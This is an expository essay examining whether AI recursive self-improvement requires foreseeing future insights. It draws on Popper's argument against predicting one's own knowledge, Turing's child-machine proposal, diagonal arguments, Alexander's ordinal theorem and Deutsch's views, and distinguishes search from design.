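# Whether recursive self-improvement requires foreseeing its own future insights

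## Self-improvement and three kinds of foresight

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's gains also make it, or its successor, better at producing further gains. To become better than its makers left it, an AI has to find out something it does not yet know. But if it knew what its next insight would be, it would already have that insight. So it seems that an AI cannot plan its own next advance, and one might conclude that it cannot set out to improve itself at all. The philosopher Karl Popper gave a well-known argument that nobody can predict their own future knowledge. Whether this rules out deliberate self-improvement depends on what an AI has to know before it starts.

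The debate about machines goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people in all intellectual activities could design even better machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind.

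### What counts as recursive self-improvement

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) breaks the process into steps: an AI system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications, and then uses the revised system both for its ordinary work and for further improvement, which makes the process recursive. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes recursive self-improvement as getting better at getting better. On Yampolskiy's account, engineering a faster kind of memory would count, but buying more memory does not, because the system runs better without becoming better at improving itself.

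Authors disagree about how much of recursive self-improvement the AI has to do alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves the term for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says this has not yet been achieved. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, uses the term much more broadly, for any process in which AI helps with its own research and development and the improved systems then help more. In this usage, "self" means only that the improvements feed back into the process. The AI need not change its own code. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, for example, reached superhuman play by learning from games it had generated, while its design stayed fixed.

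*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a similarly broad view of what can take part in the loop. It can include AI agents, people, automated tests and computing hardware, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Using more AI in the laboratory does not by itself meet that condition, and a better component may not improve a system's ability to do research. The broad view matters for the puzzle because, if the improver is a whole arrangement of programs, people and tests, no single part has to contain the plan.

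An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) sets a demanding standard for it, requiring growth to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A system can improve itself without coming close to this. Yampolskiy's example is a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain.

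### Design and search

Suppose an AI's job is to find a better training method for its successor. A training method specifies, among other things, which data the new model sees and in what order, how much the model's internal numbers change after each batch of examples, and when training stops. The successor will also do AI research, so a method that makes it a better researcher helps with the next round of improvement.

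The AI might proceed by design, using what it understands about training to work out which recipe will be better and then building it. Or it might proceed by search, writing down many candidate recipes and trying them to see which do better. Search needs an evaluator, which is the test, benchmark, proof checker or judge that decides which changes stay. The evaluator could be a program that trains a small model on each recipe for an hour and measures how well the model predicts text it has never seen. Selection means keeping the recipes that score well and basing the next batch on them.

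People already run loops like this. Fortune (2026) described how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left a coding agent to improve the training of a small language model. In two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training time. When Karpathy applied the same changes to a larger model, it trained 11% faster. Neither Karpathy nor the agent knew at the start what those 20 changes would be. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a similar loop in more detail. Its agents propose a hypothesis, edit the training code, launch the run, read a result produced by a separate evaluator, and use it to revise the next proposal.

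These cases are limited evidence for two reasons. First, Karpathy's agent improved a separate, smaller model, and nothing it found made the agent itself a better experimenter, so the improvement was not recursive. Second, a sceptic can fairly object that a tweak to a recipe is not an insight. The agents in *Auto Research* improved all three of their starting recipes, but partly by applying known techniques. Anthropic answers this kind of objection by saying that AI research consists mostly of tweaks. On its account, ideas that change the field arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. This is a company describing its own work, and it leaves open whether the rare large ideas come from the same process. But if Anthropic is even roughly right, a good deal of self-improvement could happen without those ideas.

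Design and search are best seen as two ends of a range. Yampolskiy describes a procedure close to pure search, which considers every possible program up to some length and picks one that provably improves on the present system. It will find such a program if one exists, but it needs far too much computation to be practical. Yampolskiy's alternative is a system with enough scientific competence to engineer and test its own replacement. Even this system has to test because it can't be certain that its design will work. Yampolskiy regards the fundamental open problem of the field as whether any system can intentionally invent one more capable than itself. The question is difficult mostly because "intentionally" could require a great deal of advance knowledge or very little.

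### Content, outcome and return

The AI in the example could have advance knowledge of three sorts.

- Content foresight is knowing in advance what a future insight will say. The AI can state the better training method now.
- Outcome foresight is knowing, before a test, whether a particular proposed change will help. The AI has ten candidates written out and knows that candidate 7 will beat candidate 8.
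- Return foresight is expecting that effort spent on search will pay off, without knowing which change will succeed. The AI expects 1,000 trials to turn up something better than the present method.

The puzzle is about content foresight. If the AI can state the better method and knows that it is better, it has already made the discovery and only has to implement the method. But the AI could list that method in full detail among other candidates and still lack the insight, if it can't tell which candidates will work.

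An AI can have outcome foresight without content foresight. Suppose it correctly judges that candidate 7 will beat candidate 8, because candidate 8 repeats a mistake that ruined an earlier run. It knows something about two recipes that already exist, but the method it finally adopts four rounds later may be a variant of a variant of candidate 7 that nobody has written yet. Outcome foresight also comes in degrees. An AI that picks the better of two candidates 60% of the time is often wrong but still does better than chance.

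An AI can have return foresight without any outcome foresight. Suppose that each of 1,000 trials independently has a 1 in 200 chance of beating the present method, and that the AI has no idea which trials will succeed. The probability that all 1,000 fail is 0.995^1,000, or about 0.7%. So the AI can be more than 99% sure that the search will find an improvement, even though it is 99.5% sure that any given trial will fail.

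The estimate of one in 200 usually comes from the record of earlier searches, which can mislead. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. If the true chance per trial has fallen to one in 2,000 since the AI last checked, its 1,000 trials will turn up an improvement only about 39% of the time. Return foresight can be wrong in the same ways as any other forecast, but it does not require knowing what the improvement will be.

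Good was confident that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, but added, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Good was forecasting from outside, but a machine could likewise be confident about its own future work without being able to guess the principles it will devise.

A search can succeed without even return foresight. If someone set the AI running, it would find the same improvements without expecting any. Return foresight provides a reason to run the 1,000 trials. Needing such a reason is a much weaker requirement than the one the puzzle started from, which suggests that "setting out to improve oneself" may need only a goal, a way of producing candidates, and a test.

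### Turing's experimenter

If search can work without foresight, what is foresight good for? The mathematician Alan Turing gave an early answer in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he considered how to program a machine to converse as well as a person. Writing the whole program by hand looked hopeless, since he estimated that it would take about sixty people fifty years, provided they threw nothing away. The alternative was to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it.

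The right program is still hard to find, since nobody could expect to hit on a good child machine at the first attempt. Turing proposed teaching one machine, seeing how well it learned, then trying another and seeing whether it did better or worse. He pointed out that this resembles evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, and changes to it correspond to mutations. The judgment of the experimenter, who is the evaluator in the vocabulary above, takes the place of natural selection.

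Turing hoped that the process would be faster than evolution, for two reasons. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to measure them faster. The experimenter is also not limited to random mutations. Turing wrote that an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness "can probably think of the kind of mutation which will improve it."

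Turing says only that the experimenter will "probably" think of a "kind" of change. That is much less than knowing the finished machine, and the experimenter still has to try the change out. Tracing a weakness to its cause requires understanding the current machine, and this understanding helps the experimenter choose changes that are more likely to work, without anyone foreseeing what the eventual good machine will look like. Turing did not expect this understanding to be complete. He thought the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, and able to predict its behaviour only to some extent.

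A small problem that Turing set later in the same paper shows how partial knowledge can shorten a search. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Someone who starts at 51 and works upwards reaches the answer, 81, on the thirty-first try. Someone who notices that the answer must be a perfect square has only seven numbers to check, and 81 is the second. Neither knew the answer beforehand. Turing used the problem for a different purpose, to compare checking numbers in order with picking them at random. He thought random choice would often suit a learning machine better, because such a machine probably has many satisfactory solutions to find, and a systematic search may have to go through a long stretch without any before it reaches one.

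Turing was expressing a hope rather than presenting evidence, and his experimenter was a person working on a machine from outside. But the comparison doesn't depend on the experimenter being human. *Auto Research* describes a run in which an AI agent made the kind of diagnosis Turing had in mind. The agent, which was responsible for the efficiency of the training code, traced a bottleneck to the software that computes attention, the operation by which a language model relates the words of a text to one another.

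Such foresight is more useful when trials take longer. Checking whether 81 is the square of nine takes a moment, but training a large model can take weeks. Genewein and colleagues point out that even digital researchers running at superhuman speed would have to run ever larger experiments and wait for the results. *Rehearse* (2026) tested a method in which an AI agent proposes several changes, predicts from records of similar attempts which will do best, and only then starts a training run. Over 4,000 training runs in three small research loops, adding the prediction step led to better final results for the same number of runs. The step supplies only outcome foresight, because it only compares candidates that the agent has already written.

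## Popper's argument that no one can predict their own future knowledge

Popper's argument was originally about history. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked what he called historicism, the view that history follows laws or patterns that people can discover and use to predict its course. One of his main targets was Karl Marx, who held that capitalism must break down and give way to socialism. Popper had earlier argued only that historicism was a poor method, but in the book's preface he claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons."

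The preface condenses the refutation into five steps, which McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out and examines:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
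5. So the basic aim of historicism is misconceived, and historicism collapses.

McDonough illustrates the reasoning with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from what people then knew about population and resources. Malthus could not have known what later generations would learn about producing food. Marx's own books also added to human knowledge. Capitalists could read them, learn about the weaknesses of capitalism and change their practices to prevent the revolution he predicted.

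Popper accepted some social predictions, such as an economist's prediction that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. Astronomers can predict unconditionally when the next eclipse will happen, but only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought human society was neither isolated nor repetitive. He concluded that reformers should pursue one specific goal at a time and correct their mistakes as they go, because they cannot plan for knowledge that nobody has yet.

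### Predicting a discovery and making it

The argument depends mainly on its second step. Popper's informal reason for this step is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example of the internet. If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of how the internet would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957, not a future discovery. Popper found his informal reason convincing but admitted that it was not a logical proof.

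Philosophers have criticised Popper's reasoning for decades, including Peter Urbach in *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?* (1978). In *Popper and the Course of History*, published in Mises Wire, David Gordon argues that Popper has only defined "future knowledge" as knowledge that we don't have now. On his reading, the definition means we have no future knowledge now, but it doesn't rule out predicting what people will later accept as knowledge. A successful prediction just won't count as future knowledge under the definition.

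Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper's reason does not show that people in the future will know anything we don't know today.

One reply is that people have discovered a great deal that nobody anticipated, and that this will probably continue. Gordon agrees and would bet on it, but points out that this is a conjecture from experience, whereas Popper claimed to have a proof from logic. Popper could answer that his statement was conditional, since he wrote that *if* human knowledge grows, we cannot anticipate it. This answer seems right as far as it goes, and anyone still looking for an unknown method has already granted the condition.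 But Gordon's objection does show how little the informal argument establishes. The argument implies only that whatever a person works out today is no longer left to discover tomorrow, and it puts no limit on how much they can work out today.

The discovery of Neptune shows why the informal argument applies to knowledge and not to guesses. In the nineteenth century, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted, and John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain the difference. Johann Galle then looked and found it. In one sense Adams and Le Verrier had predicted the content of Galle's discovery, but until he looked, they had a well-supported hypothesis that could still have been wrong. If they had been entitled to be certain, there would have been little left for Galle to discover.

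### A machine that has to predict itself

The 1957 preface also mentions a stricter proof. Popper said it showed that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine," can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He had published a version in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950) and gave a longer treatment in *The Open Universe* (1982).

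In these works Popper was arguing against the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the laws of physics and the exact position and velocity of every particle, and claimed that it could calculate the whole future. Popper asked what would happen if this intelligence were a physical machine inside the world it was predicting. According to Takács in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Popper assumes that the machine knows every physical law and can do all the relevant mathematics.

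McDonough defends the second step differently, using Popper's belief that the world is more like a cloud than a clock and that its future is not fixed. The argument about self-prediction is more interesting because it is meant to work even if the world is completely deterministic.

Suppose someone asks the machine at noon for a complete description of the state it will be in at one o'clock.

1. The machine's state at one o'clock depends on what it does between noon and one.
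2. During that hour it is working on the prediction. A complete description therefore has to cover this work, including everything the machine has written into its own memory.
3. Describing a step of work takes time and is itself a step of work. If the machine logs everything it does, then it also has to log the making of each log entry.
4. So the description keeps falling behind, and the machine can't finish it before one o'clock arrives.

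An identical copy of the machine would do no better. Suppose the original needs an hour to reach some result. A copy that starts at noon and follows the same steps at the same speed reaches the result at one o'clock at the earliest. If the copy finds a short cut that takes ten minutes, it has made the discovery sooner, at ten past twelve, and the informal argument applies again.

The proof shows that no machine can completely predict its own future, including the results of work it has not yet done. A machine can still easily predict parts of its future. For example, a program that waits for an hour and then prints the word "done" can predict at noon what it will print at one, because the output does not depend on anything it has yet to compute.

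In his 1950 paper, Popper also used a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine could check, leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Popper considered asking a machine today whether it will later be able to answer a question of this kind about the information it then has. Takács notes that this version depends on whether Gödel's theorem applies to physical prediction. There is some reason to doubt that it does, since an engineer could build a machine that prints an error message whenever it receives a mathematical question, and its response would be perfectly predictable.

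### A program that does the opposite

A very short program, Contrary, shows a related difficulty. It reads a prediction of what it will print, either 0 or 1, and then prints the other digit. Nobody can give Contrary a correct prediction, however much they know about it.

Takács describes a physical version with a red bulb and a blue bulb. At 11:59, a superintelligent predictor has to predict which bulb will be lit at noon by pressing a red or a blue button. It knows exactly how the device works and has as much computing power as it needs. But a simple circuit in the device detects which button the predictor has pressed and lights the bulb of the other color. More intelligence doesn't help, because neither button gives a correct answer.

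Neither device does anything random, and anyone who has seen the prediction can immediately say what Contrary will print. The failure of prediction is therefore no reason to think that Contrary's output was undetermined. This counts against the larger conclusion that Takács finds in Popper, that the impossibility of self-prediction suggests that the universe is not deterministic.

Logicians call this kind of reasoning a diagonal argument. Turing used one to show that no program can solve what is now known as the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose there were such a program, called Checker. Then someone could write a second program, Spoiler, that works like this:

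- Spoiler takes the text of any program and asks Checker whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input.
- If Checker answers yes, Spoiler runs forever.
- If Checker answers no, Spoiler stops.

When Spoiler runs on its own text, it stops if Checker's output is "runs forever" and runs forever if Checker's output is "stops". Either way Checker is wrong, so no such program can exist. The name "diagonal" comes from an imagined table with a row for each program and a column for each program's text. Spoiler differs from each program in the table at the diagonal entry, where that program runs on its own text.

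Takács reports that the philosopher Victor Gijsbers thinks the puzzle about prediction has the same structure as Turing's proof. The comparison helps show how limited the result about prediction is, because Turing proved only that no single method can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will stop. For many programs, it is easy to tell.

A program that reads a prediction and prints 0 or 1 can follow one of only four rules: always print 0, always print 1, print the prediction, or print its opposite, as Contrary does. Under each of the first three rules, at least one prediction comes true. So an announced prediction can affect the result and still be correct. It is bound to fail only if every possible announcement would make itself false.

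This matters for an argument by Donald MacKay about human decisions, which Takács adapts. Suppose Peter's brain is fully deterministic, and a computer calculates his later decision from the brain's present state. Reading the prediction changes Peter's brain, so the calculation no longer starts from the right state. The computer can recalculate from the new state, but reading the new result would change his brain again.

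Takács concludes that Peter can never predict with certainty what he will do. But the argument shows that Peter's prediction might fail, not that it must. If Peter was about to order paella and reads that he will, he may well still order it.

### Outside predictors and rough forecasts

Both Contrary and the bulbs depend on the prediction reaching the thing predicted. Takács discusses an objection from the philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers, who argue that the puzzle arises only if the predictor is part of the same universe as the thing it predicts, the prediction is revealed, and the thing predicted responds by doing the opposite. If I correctly predict how Jacob will vote and post him the prediction in a letter he opens only after voting, he has no chance to prove me wrong.

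An outside predictor may also have more resources. Suppose one machine takes an hour to work something out, and another runs 1,000 times as fast. If the fast machine has a complete description of the slow one and of everything that will affect it, it can simulate the whole hour in 3.6 seconds and write down the answer well before the slow machine reaches it.

Gijsbers replies that even an outside predictor can fail. If the predictor uses a procedure that the system can also run, the system can work out the prediction for itself and do the opposite, even if nobody reveals it. This seems correct, but only if the system can run the procedure in time. In the example above, the slow machine would need the full hour to repeat what the fast one did in 3.6 seconds. A faster predictor that keeps its answer secret can therefore still succeed.

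Takács thinks this does not rescue the prediction of one's own knowledge, because Rummens and Cuypers overlook the case in which the predictor and the thing predicted are the same. A person who writes down what they are going to discover and seals it in a letter to themselves already knows what the letter says. And if a fast machine simulates a slow scientist and reads off the scientist's discovery, the machine now knows it too, so it has predicted the scientist's future knowledge but none of its own. Popper similarly held that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, because anyone who made the prediction would belong to that society.

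Another common objection is that forecasts can be rough. Gordon mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who had the general idea of television and predicted it without understanding how to make a television set. Sandberg (2021), in *Popper vs macrohistory*, also holds that Popper's critique of historical prediction goes too far, and distinguishes forms of prediction that seem possible from forms that do not.

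Popper can fairly reply that a rough forecast leaves out exactly what later researchers have to discover. He could add that an unforeseen discovery might upset even a rough forecast, as happened with Malthus's. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make all rough forecasts worthless, because some outcomes depend much less than others on what people learn in the meantime.

Forecasts that give only probabilities do not automatically escape the diagonal argument. Someone could rewrite Contrary so that it prints 1 whenever the announced probability of a 1 is below 50%, and prints 0 otherwise. Every forecast would then favor the wrong output or, at exactly 50%, favor neither. Most forecasts do better because the systems they predict do not take the forecast as input and do the opposite.

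### What the argument rules out

Popper's reasoning shows that nobody can know today the content of a discovery they will only make tomorrow. The stricter proof also shows that no machine can calculate its own entire future, including all of its future results. Greater intelligence does not remove either limit, although a more intelligent researcher may make a discovery sooner.

Popper's argument does not affect return foresight, because one can expect a search to succeed without describing what it will find. His separate warning about trends does apply. He distinguished laws from trends, which can change or reverse when the conditions behind them change, and he thought technical progress was one of the trends that had misled historicists. But he accepted that observing trends can be useful, and he allowed predictions about what will happen under stated conditions. "If the success rate stays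 close to what it has been, a long search will probably find something" is a prediction of this kind.

Foreseeing a trial's outcome is a harder case, because a researcher who could calculate the outcome with certainty would already have the knowledge the trial was supposed to provide. But a fallible judgment about the outcome still leaves the researcher something to learn from the trial. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed *The Open Universe* for the London Review of Books, summarised Popper as arguing that no calculator can predict its own future "with certainty." This does not rule out predictions that are right more often than chance.

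The problem of feedback is usually mild here too. The forecast of a training run's score is not an input to the run, so it cannot change the score. Predicting several rounds ahead is harder, because predicting the later candidates in detail would require predicting what the researcher will learn from the earlier ones.

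## The step from unpredictable knowledge to machines that cannot improve themselves

Popper's argument limits what anyone can know in advance, but it leaves open what a machine has to know in order to improve. To conclude that an AI cannot improve itself, someone has to add a premise about that. Written out in full, the argument might run:

1. To become more intelligent, an AI needs insights that it does not yet have.
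2. It cannot predict those insights.
3. It can improve itself only by making changes that it can predict will work.
4. So it cannot improve itself.

No published work seems to contain the argument in exactly this form. Yampolskiy comes closest. His list of possible obstacles to recursive self-improvement includes one that resembles premise 2: "An agent cannot predict what it will think without thinking it first." Shortly afterwards, he sketches a proof that no program can intentionally improve itself.

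The proof starts with a program that cannot solve some hard problem. Suppose the program rewrites its own code and then solves the problem. The program did the rewriting, so the rewriting was part of how it solved the problem. The program could therefore solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption.

The problem with the proof is that "cannot solve" is ambiguous. A student who has never studied calculus cannot find the area under a curve today, but she may be able to after a year's course. If "cannot solve" means that the program's present code would fail, the program could still succeed later with different code, without contradiction. If it means that the program would fail even after any amount of rewriting, the proof assumes what it is supposed to show. The proof also doesn't depend on intention or foresight, so if it worked, it would rule out accidental improvement as well. Yampolskiy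 offers it as one argument among several and treats the question as open.

### A theorem about designers and their successors

The logician Samuel Alexander makes a more careful argument in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019). He proved that if one idealized machine knows the code of another, and knows that the other's mathematical beliefs are all true, then the first machine is more intelligent than the second. Designers usually know the code of what they design and want its beliefs to be true, so the result suggests that a machine cannot knowingly design a machine more intelligent than itself.

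The proof measures intelligence with ordinals, which continue counting past the whole numbers. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, the next is ω+1, and so on. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) gives a plainer version in which certain computer programs name ordinals. Each of these programs names the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal its outputs name. A program that prints nothing therefore names 0, a program that prints only that program names 1, and a program that prints names of 0, 1, 2 and so on forever names ω. A machine's intelligence is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal it can name this way.

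Now suppose a parent machine knows its child's code.

1. The parent can write a program that prints every ordinal-naming program the child would ever recognise.
2. The parent knows that the child makes no mistakes, so it knows that everything on this list really does name an ordinal.
3. The parent therefore knows that its own new program names an ordinal too, and this ordinal is larger than any the child can name.

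No sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so a line of such parents and children must eventually end. The result also covers a machine that modifies itself or picks its successor at random from a list.

The theorem still allows a good deal of improvement. Alexander points out that the child may be faster than its parent and better at solving problems, because the measure covers only mathematical knowledge and gives each machine unlimited time. Two parents could also avoid the theorem's limit by each writing half of the child's code and keeping it secret from the other.

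The key condition is that the parent must *know* that the child is free of error, firmly enough to deduce further truths from it. A parent that has tested its child on 10,000 problems and found no mistakes has good evidence, but not this kind of knowledge. So the theorem applies only if a designer insists on certainty about its successor rather than relying on tests.

### Two meanings of "predict"

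Premise 1 is hard to deny, although some of the insights may be very small. Premise 2 follows from Popper's argument if it is about content foresight, which means knowing in advance what the insights will be. But premise 3 is about outcome foresight, which means knowing that a particular change will help. The argument is valid only if "predict" has the same meaning throughout, and neither meaning makes all the premises true.

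If the word always refers to content foresight, premise 3 means that an AI can make a change only if it could have stated that change before it began searching. This is false of any AI that writes new candidates during the search. For example, it may start with no training recipe in mind and write ten within an hour.

If the word instead always refers to outcome foresight, Premise 2 no longer follows from Popper. He ruled out only certain knowledge of a result, and an AI may be able to judge that one candidate will probably beat another. Premise 3 is still false, because an AI that can't judge this can test both candidates and compare the results. Karpathy's agent could not predict which changes would work, so it ran 700 experiments and found 20 useful ones.

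Premise 3 is close to the true claim that, to improve reliably, an AI should keep only the changes it has some reason to think are improvements. But that reason can come from a test, after the AI has written the change and before it decides whether to keep it. Popper's argument is about what the AI knows when it starts. Premise 3 probably seems plausible because people easily confuse what the AI must know at the start with what it must know when it adopts a change.

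The conclusion that an AI cannot improve itself at all follows only if premise 3 holds for every useful change, including the ones that are easy to test. A defender of the premise could point out that some changes are impossible to test before adopting them, or that a test may require too many resources or be misleading. An AI may well need to predict the outcome of those changes, but that doesn't establish the premise for the rest.

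### Science without foresight

The same four steps apply to people. Scientists need insights they lack in order to know more, and they cannot predict those insights. If they could make progress only through ideas they could predict would work, science could never have advanced. But science did advance, and premises 1 and 2 are as true of scientists as of machines, so premise 3 must be false.

In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) argued that science is the strongest evidence that open-ended self-improvement is possible. Many AI researchers called the belief that a machine could improve itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy", because decades of learning programs had eventually stopped improving. Hall pointed out that individual scientists also have limits, since they absorb knowledge slowly, forget things and die. The scientific community keeps learning anyway, and he saw no upper bound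 on what it could learn. He added that if people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a system that imitates the whole community.

The scientific community has improved its ability to make discoveries as well as its theories, even though scientists' brains are much the same as they were in Newton's time. It now has better instruments, statistical methods and computers, and nobody foresaw these in detail either. Hall's belief that science has no upper bound is an extrapolation and could be wrong, but premise 3 would still fail, because it implies that science should not have progressed at all.

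Premise 3 also conflicts with Popper's account of how knowledge grows. The physicist David Deutsch's 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* describes this growth as guessing and criticism, in which people conjecture an idea, look for errors in it, and then conjecture a better one. Most guesses are wrong at first, since there are many more ways of being wrong than of being right. On this account, nobody has to know that an idea will succeed before proposing it, and even an idea that has survived every test so far may turn out to be false. Someone who relies on Popper for premise 2 therefore can't also rely on him for premise 3.

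### Luck and the distance between discoveries

Some critics make the weaker claim that self-improvement may be possible but slow. Alexander Kruel's 2011 post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* compares intelligence to a searchlight for finding things nobody yet knows to look for. A more intelligent system has a brighter light, but the next discovery may also be further away. Progress speeds up only if the light's range grows faster than that distance.

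Kruel accepts that intelligence, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, run deliberate experiments and copy other people's solutions. He thinks these advantages mostly help improve existing ideas. He argues that intelligence and evolution both depend on "dumb luck" to find anything really new. Even Einstein was lucky to be born when earlier discoveries had prepared the way for his.

The best reply is that even if every discovery depends on luck, a system that runs a thousand trials a day will on average make one sooner than a system that runs ten. Suppose the first discovery takes 200 trials on average and the next takes 400. If the first discovery lets the system run trials twice as fast, the second will take as long as the first. If trials run three times as fast, the second will take less time, and if they run less than twice as fast, it will take more. Kruel may be right that the distance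 between discoveries grows, but the role of luck alone doesn't show which of these cases is most common.

One commenter replied to Kruel that more innovation happens where there are more scientists, where they are more able, and where they have more time and closer contact with each other. This is some evidence that discovery responds to intelligence and effort, although able scientists also tend to have more money and better equipment. Another commenter gave evidence for Kruel's view, noting that some major universities now have more scientists than they had at any point in the nineteenth century, but ideas as big as evolution or Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism do not arrive constantly.

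Kruel also asked why nobody had seen a learning program teach itself chess from the rules alone. This was a fair challenge at the time, but AlphaZero later did it, which shows that a program can discover a great deal by trial and error without much initial knowledge. But chess has fixed rules and a fixed goal, and some critics think scientific discovery is different for that reason.

### Deutsch on search with a fixed goal

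Deutsch argues that every improvement in chess programs, from Turing's first design in 1948 onwards, came from restricting the program more tightly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. This works when the goal never changes. A scientist also has to decide which problems are worth solving and what would count as a good solution, and those decisions may change as the work goes on. Deutsch concludes that people who want to build a general intelligence will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

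An earlier essay by Deutsch, which the discussion page *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes, illustrates the point with dark matter, the unseen material that physicists infer from its gravity. Suppose a programmer wants a program to produce new explanations of dark matter and gives it a list of acceptable ones. Any explanation the program outputs from the list won't be new, because the programmer must already have created it to write the list. This applies Popper's point about content foresight to the programmer instead of the machine.

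But a programmer can specify a test without listing the answers that would pass it. The clearest cases are in mathematics, where people can know what would count as a proof before anyone has found one. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge published the formal proof in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

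Deutsch could answer that people had chosen the problem long before, and that a proof is not the same as an explanation. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) begins with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. Also, no program can check an explanation of dark matter the way Lean checks a proof. These are reasonable doubts about how many problems have a good test. But at least some rounds of self-improvement may require nothing as hard to judge as a theory of dark matter. For example, an AI can check whether a new training method is faster by timing it.

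Deutsch calls the quest for understanding "a search problem" in the broadest sense, but one in which people create and revise the objectives as they search. A commenter on another page about his essay *Creative blocks* argued similarly that creativity must use some form of search, and that experience with similar problems makes the search more efficient. So the disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can build a search that revises its own goals well.

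Deutsch thinks machines could in principle do this. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he discusses a test that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed. Deutsch would find it convincing evidence of general intelligence if a future model solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it.

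Some of Deutsch's followers go further. The blog post *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* argues that people can already create any knowledge that can be created, and that anything that can create some knowledge can create all of it. It concludes that an AI could never improve itself beyond the human potential for creating knowledge. The post does not count the Go program AlphaGo as an exception, because it credits the creativity to AlphaGo's programmers.

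A reader of the post offered AlphaZero as a counterexample. The reply was that its programmers had known that playing against oneself is a good way to learn chess and a bad way to learn poetry. This is true, and it shows that they contributed something important. But they contributed a method of learning, and the program then found strategies they had not put into it. If finding those strategies doesn't count as creating knowledge, an AI could presumably also find better training methods without creating knowledge in the post's sense.

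Even if people and machines can understand exactly the same things, they may come to understand them at very different speeds. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch denied that there could be a superhuman mind as such and wrote that people and AIs would always be equal "in every important sense". The mathematician Olle Häggström (2022) objected in the blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* that, by similar reasoning, he could not lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen, since both are human and so equally universal.

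This objection counts against the claim that people and machines are equal in every important sense, but not against the claim that people could eventually understand whatever a machine discovers. Deutsch accepted that technology could speed up thinking and add working memory. His followers reply that people are limited more by their existing ideas than by the speed of their brains, and that the same would be true of an AI. They may be right about how much extra speed would help, but that does not show that an AI can't improve itself.

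### Whether a program can outgrow its own code

Another version of the argument treats the AI as a closed system. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose an AI with a million bits of code writes a successor without outside input. Running that code produces the successor, so the successor's complexity can't be much more than a million bits.

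Yampolskiy reports a proof by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney that the complexity of a self-improving program grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds of improvement. The original program and the number n are enough to describe the version that exists after n rounds, and writing a number as large as a million takes only about 20 bits. Yampolskiy takes this to imply that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

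That conclusion doesn't follow, because complexity in this sense isn't the same as ability. A long record of coin tosses is extremely complex but can't do anything. A short program that learns quickly may be much more useful than a long table of answers. The measure also ignores running time, so two programs can be equally complex even if one takes a second to solve a problem and the other takes a thousand years.

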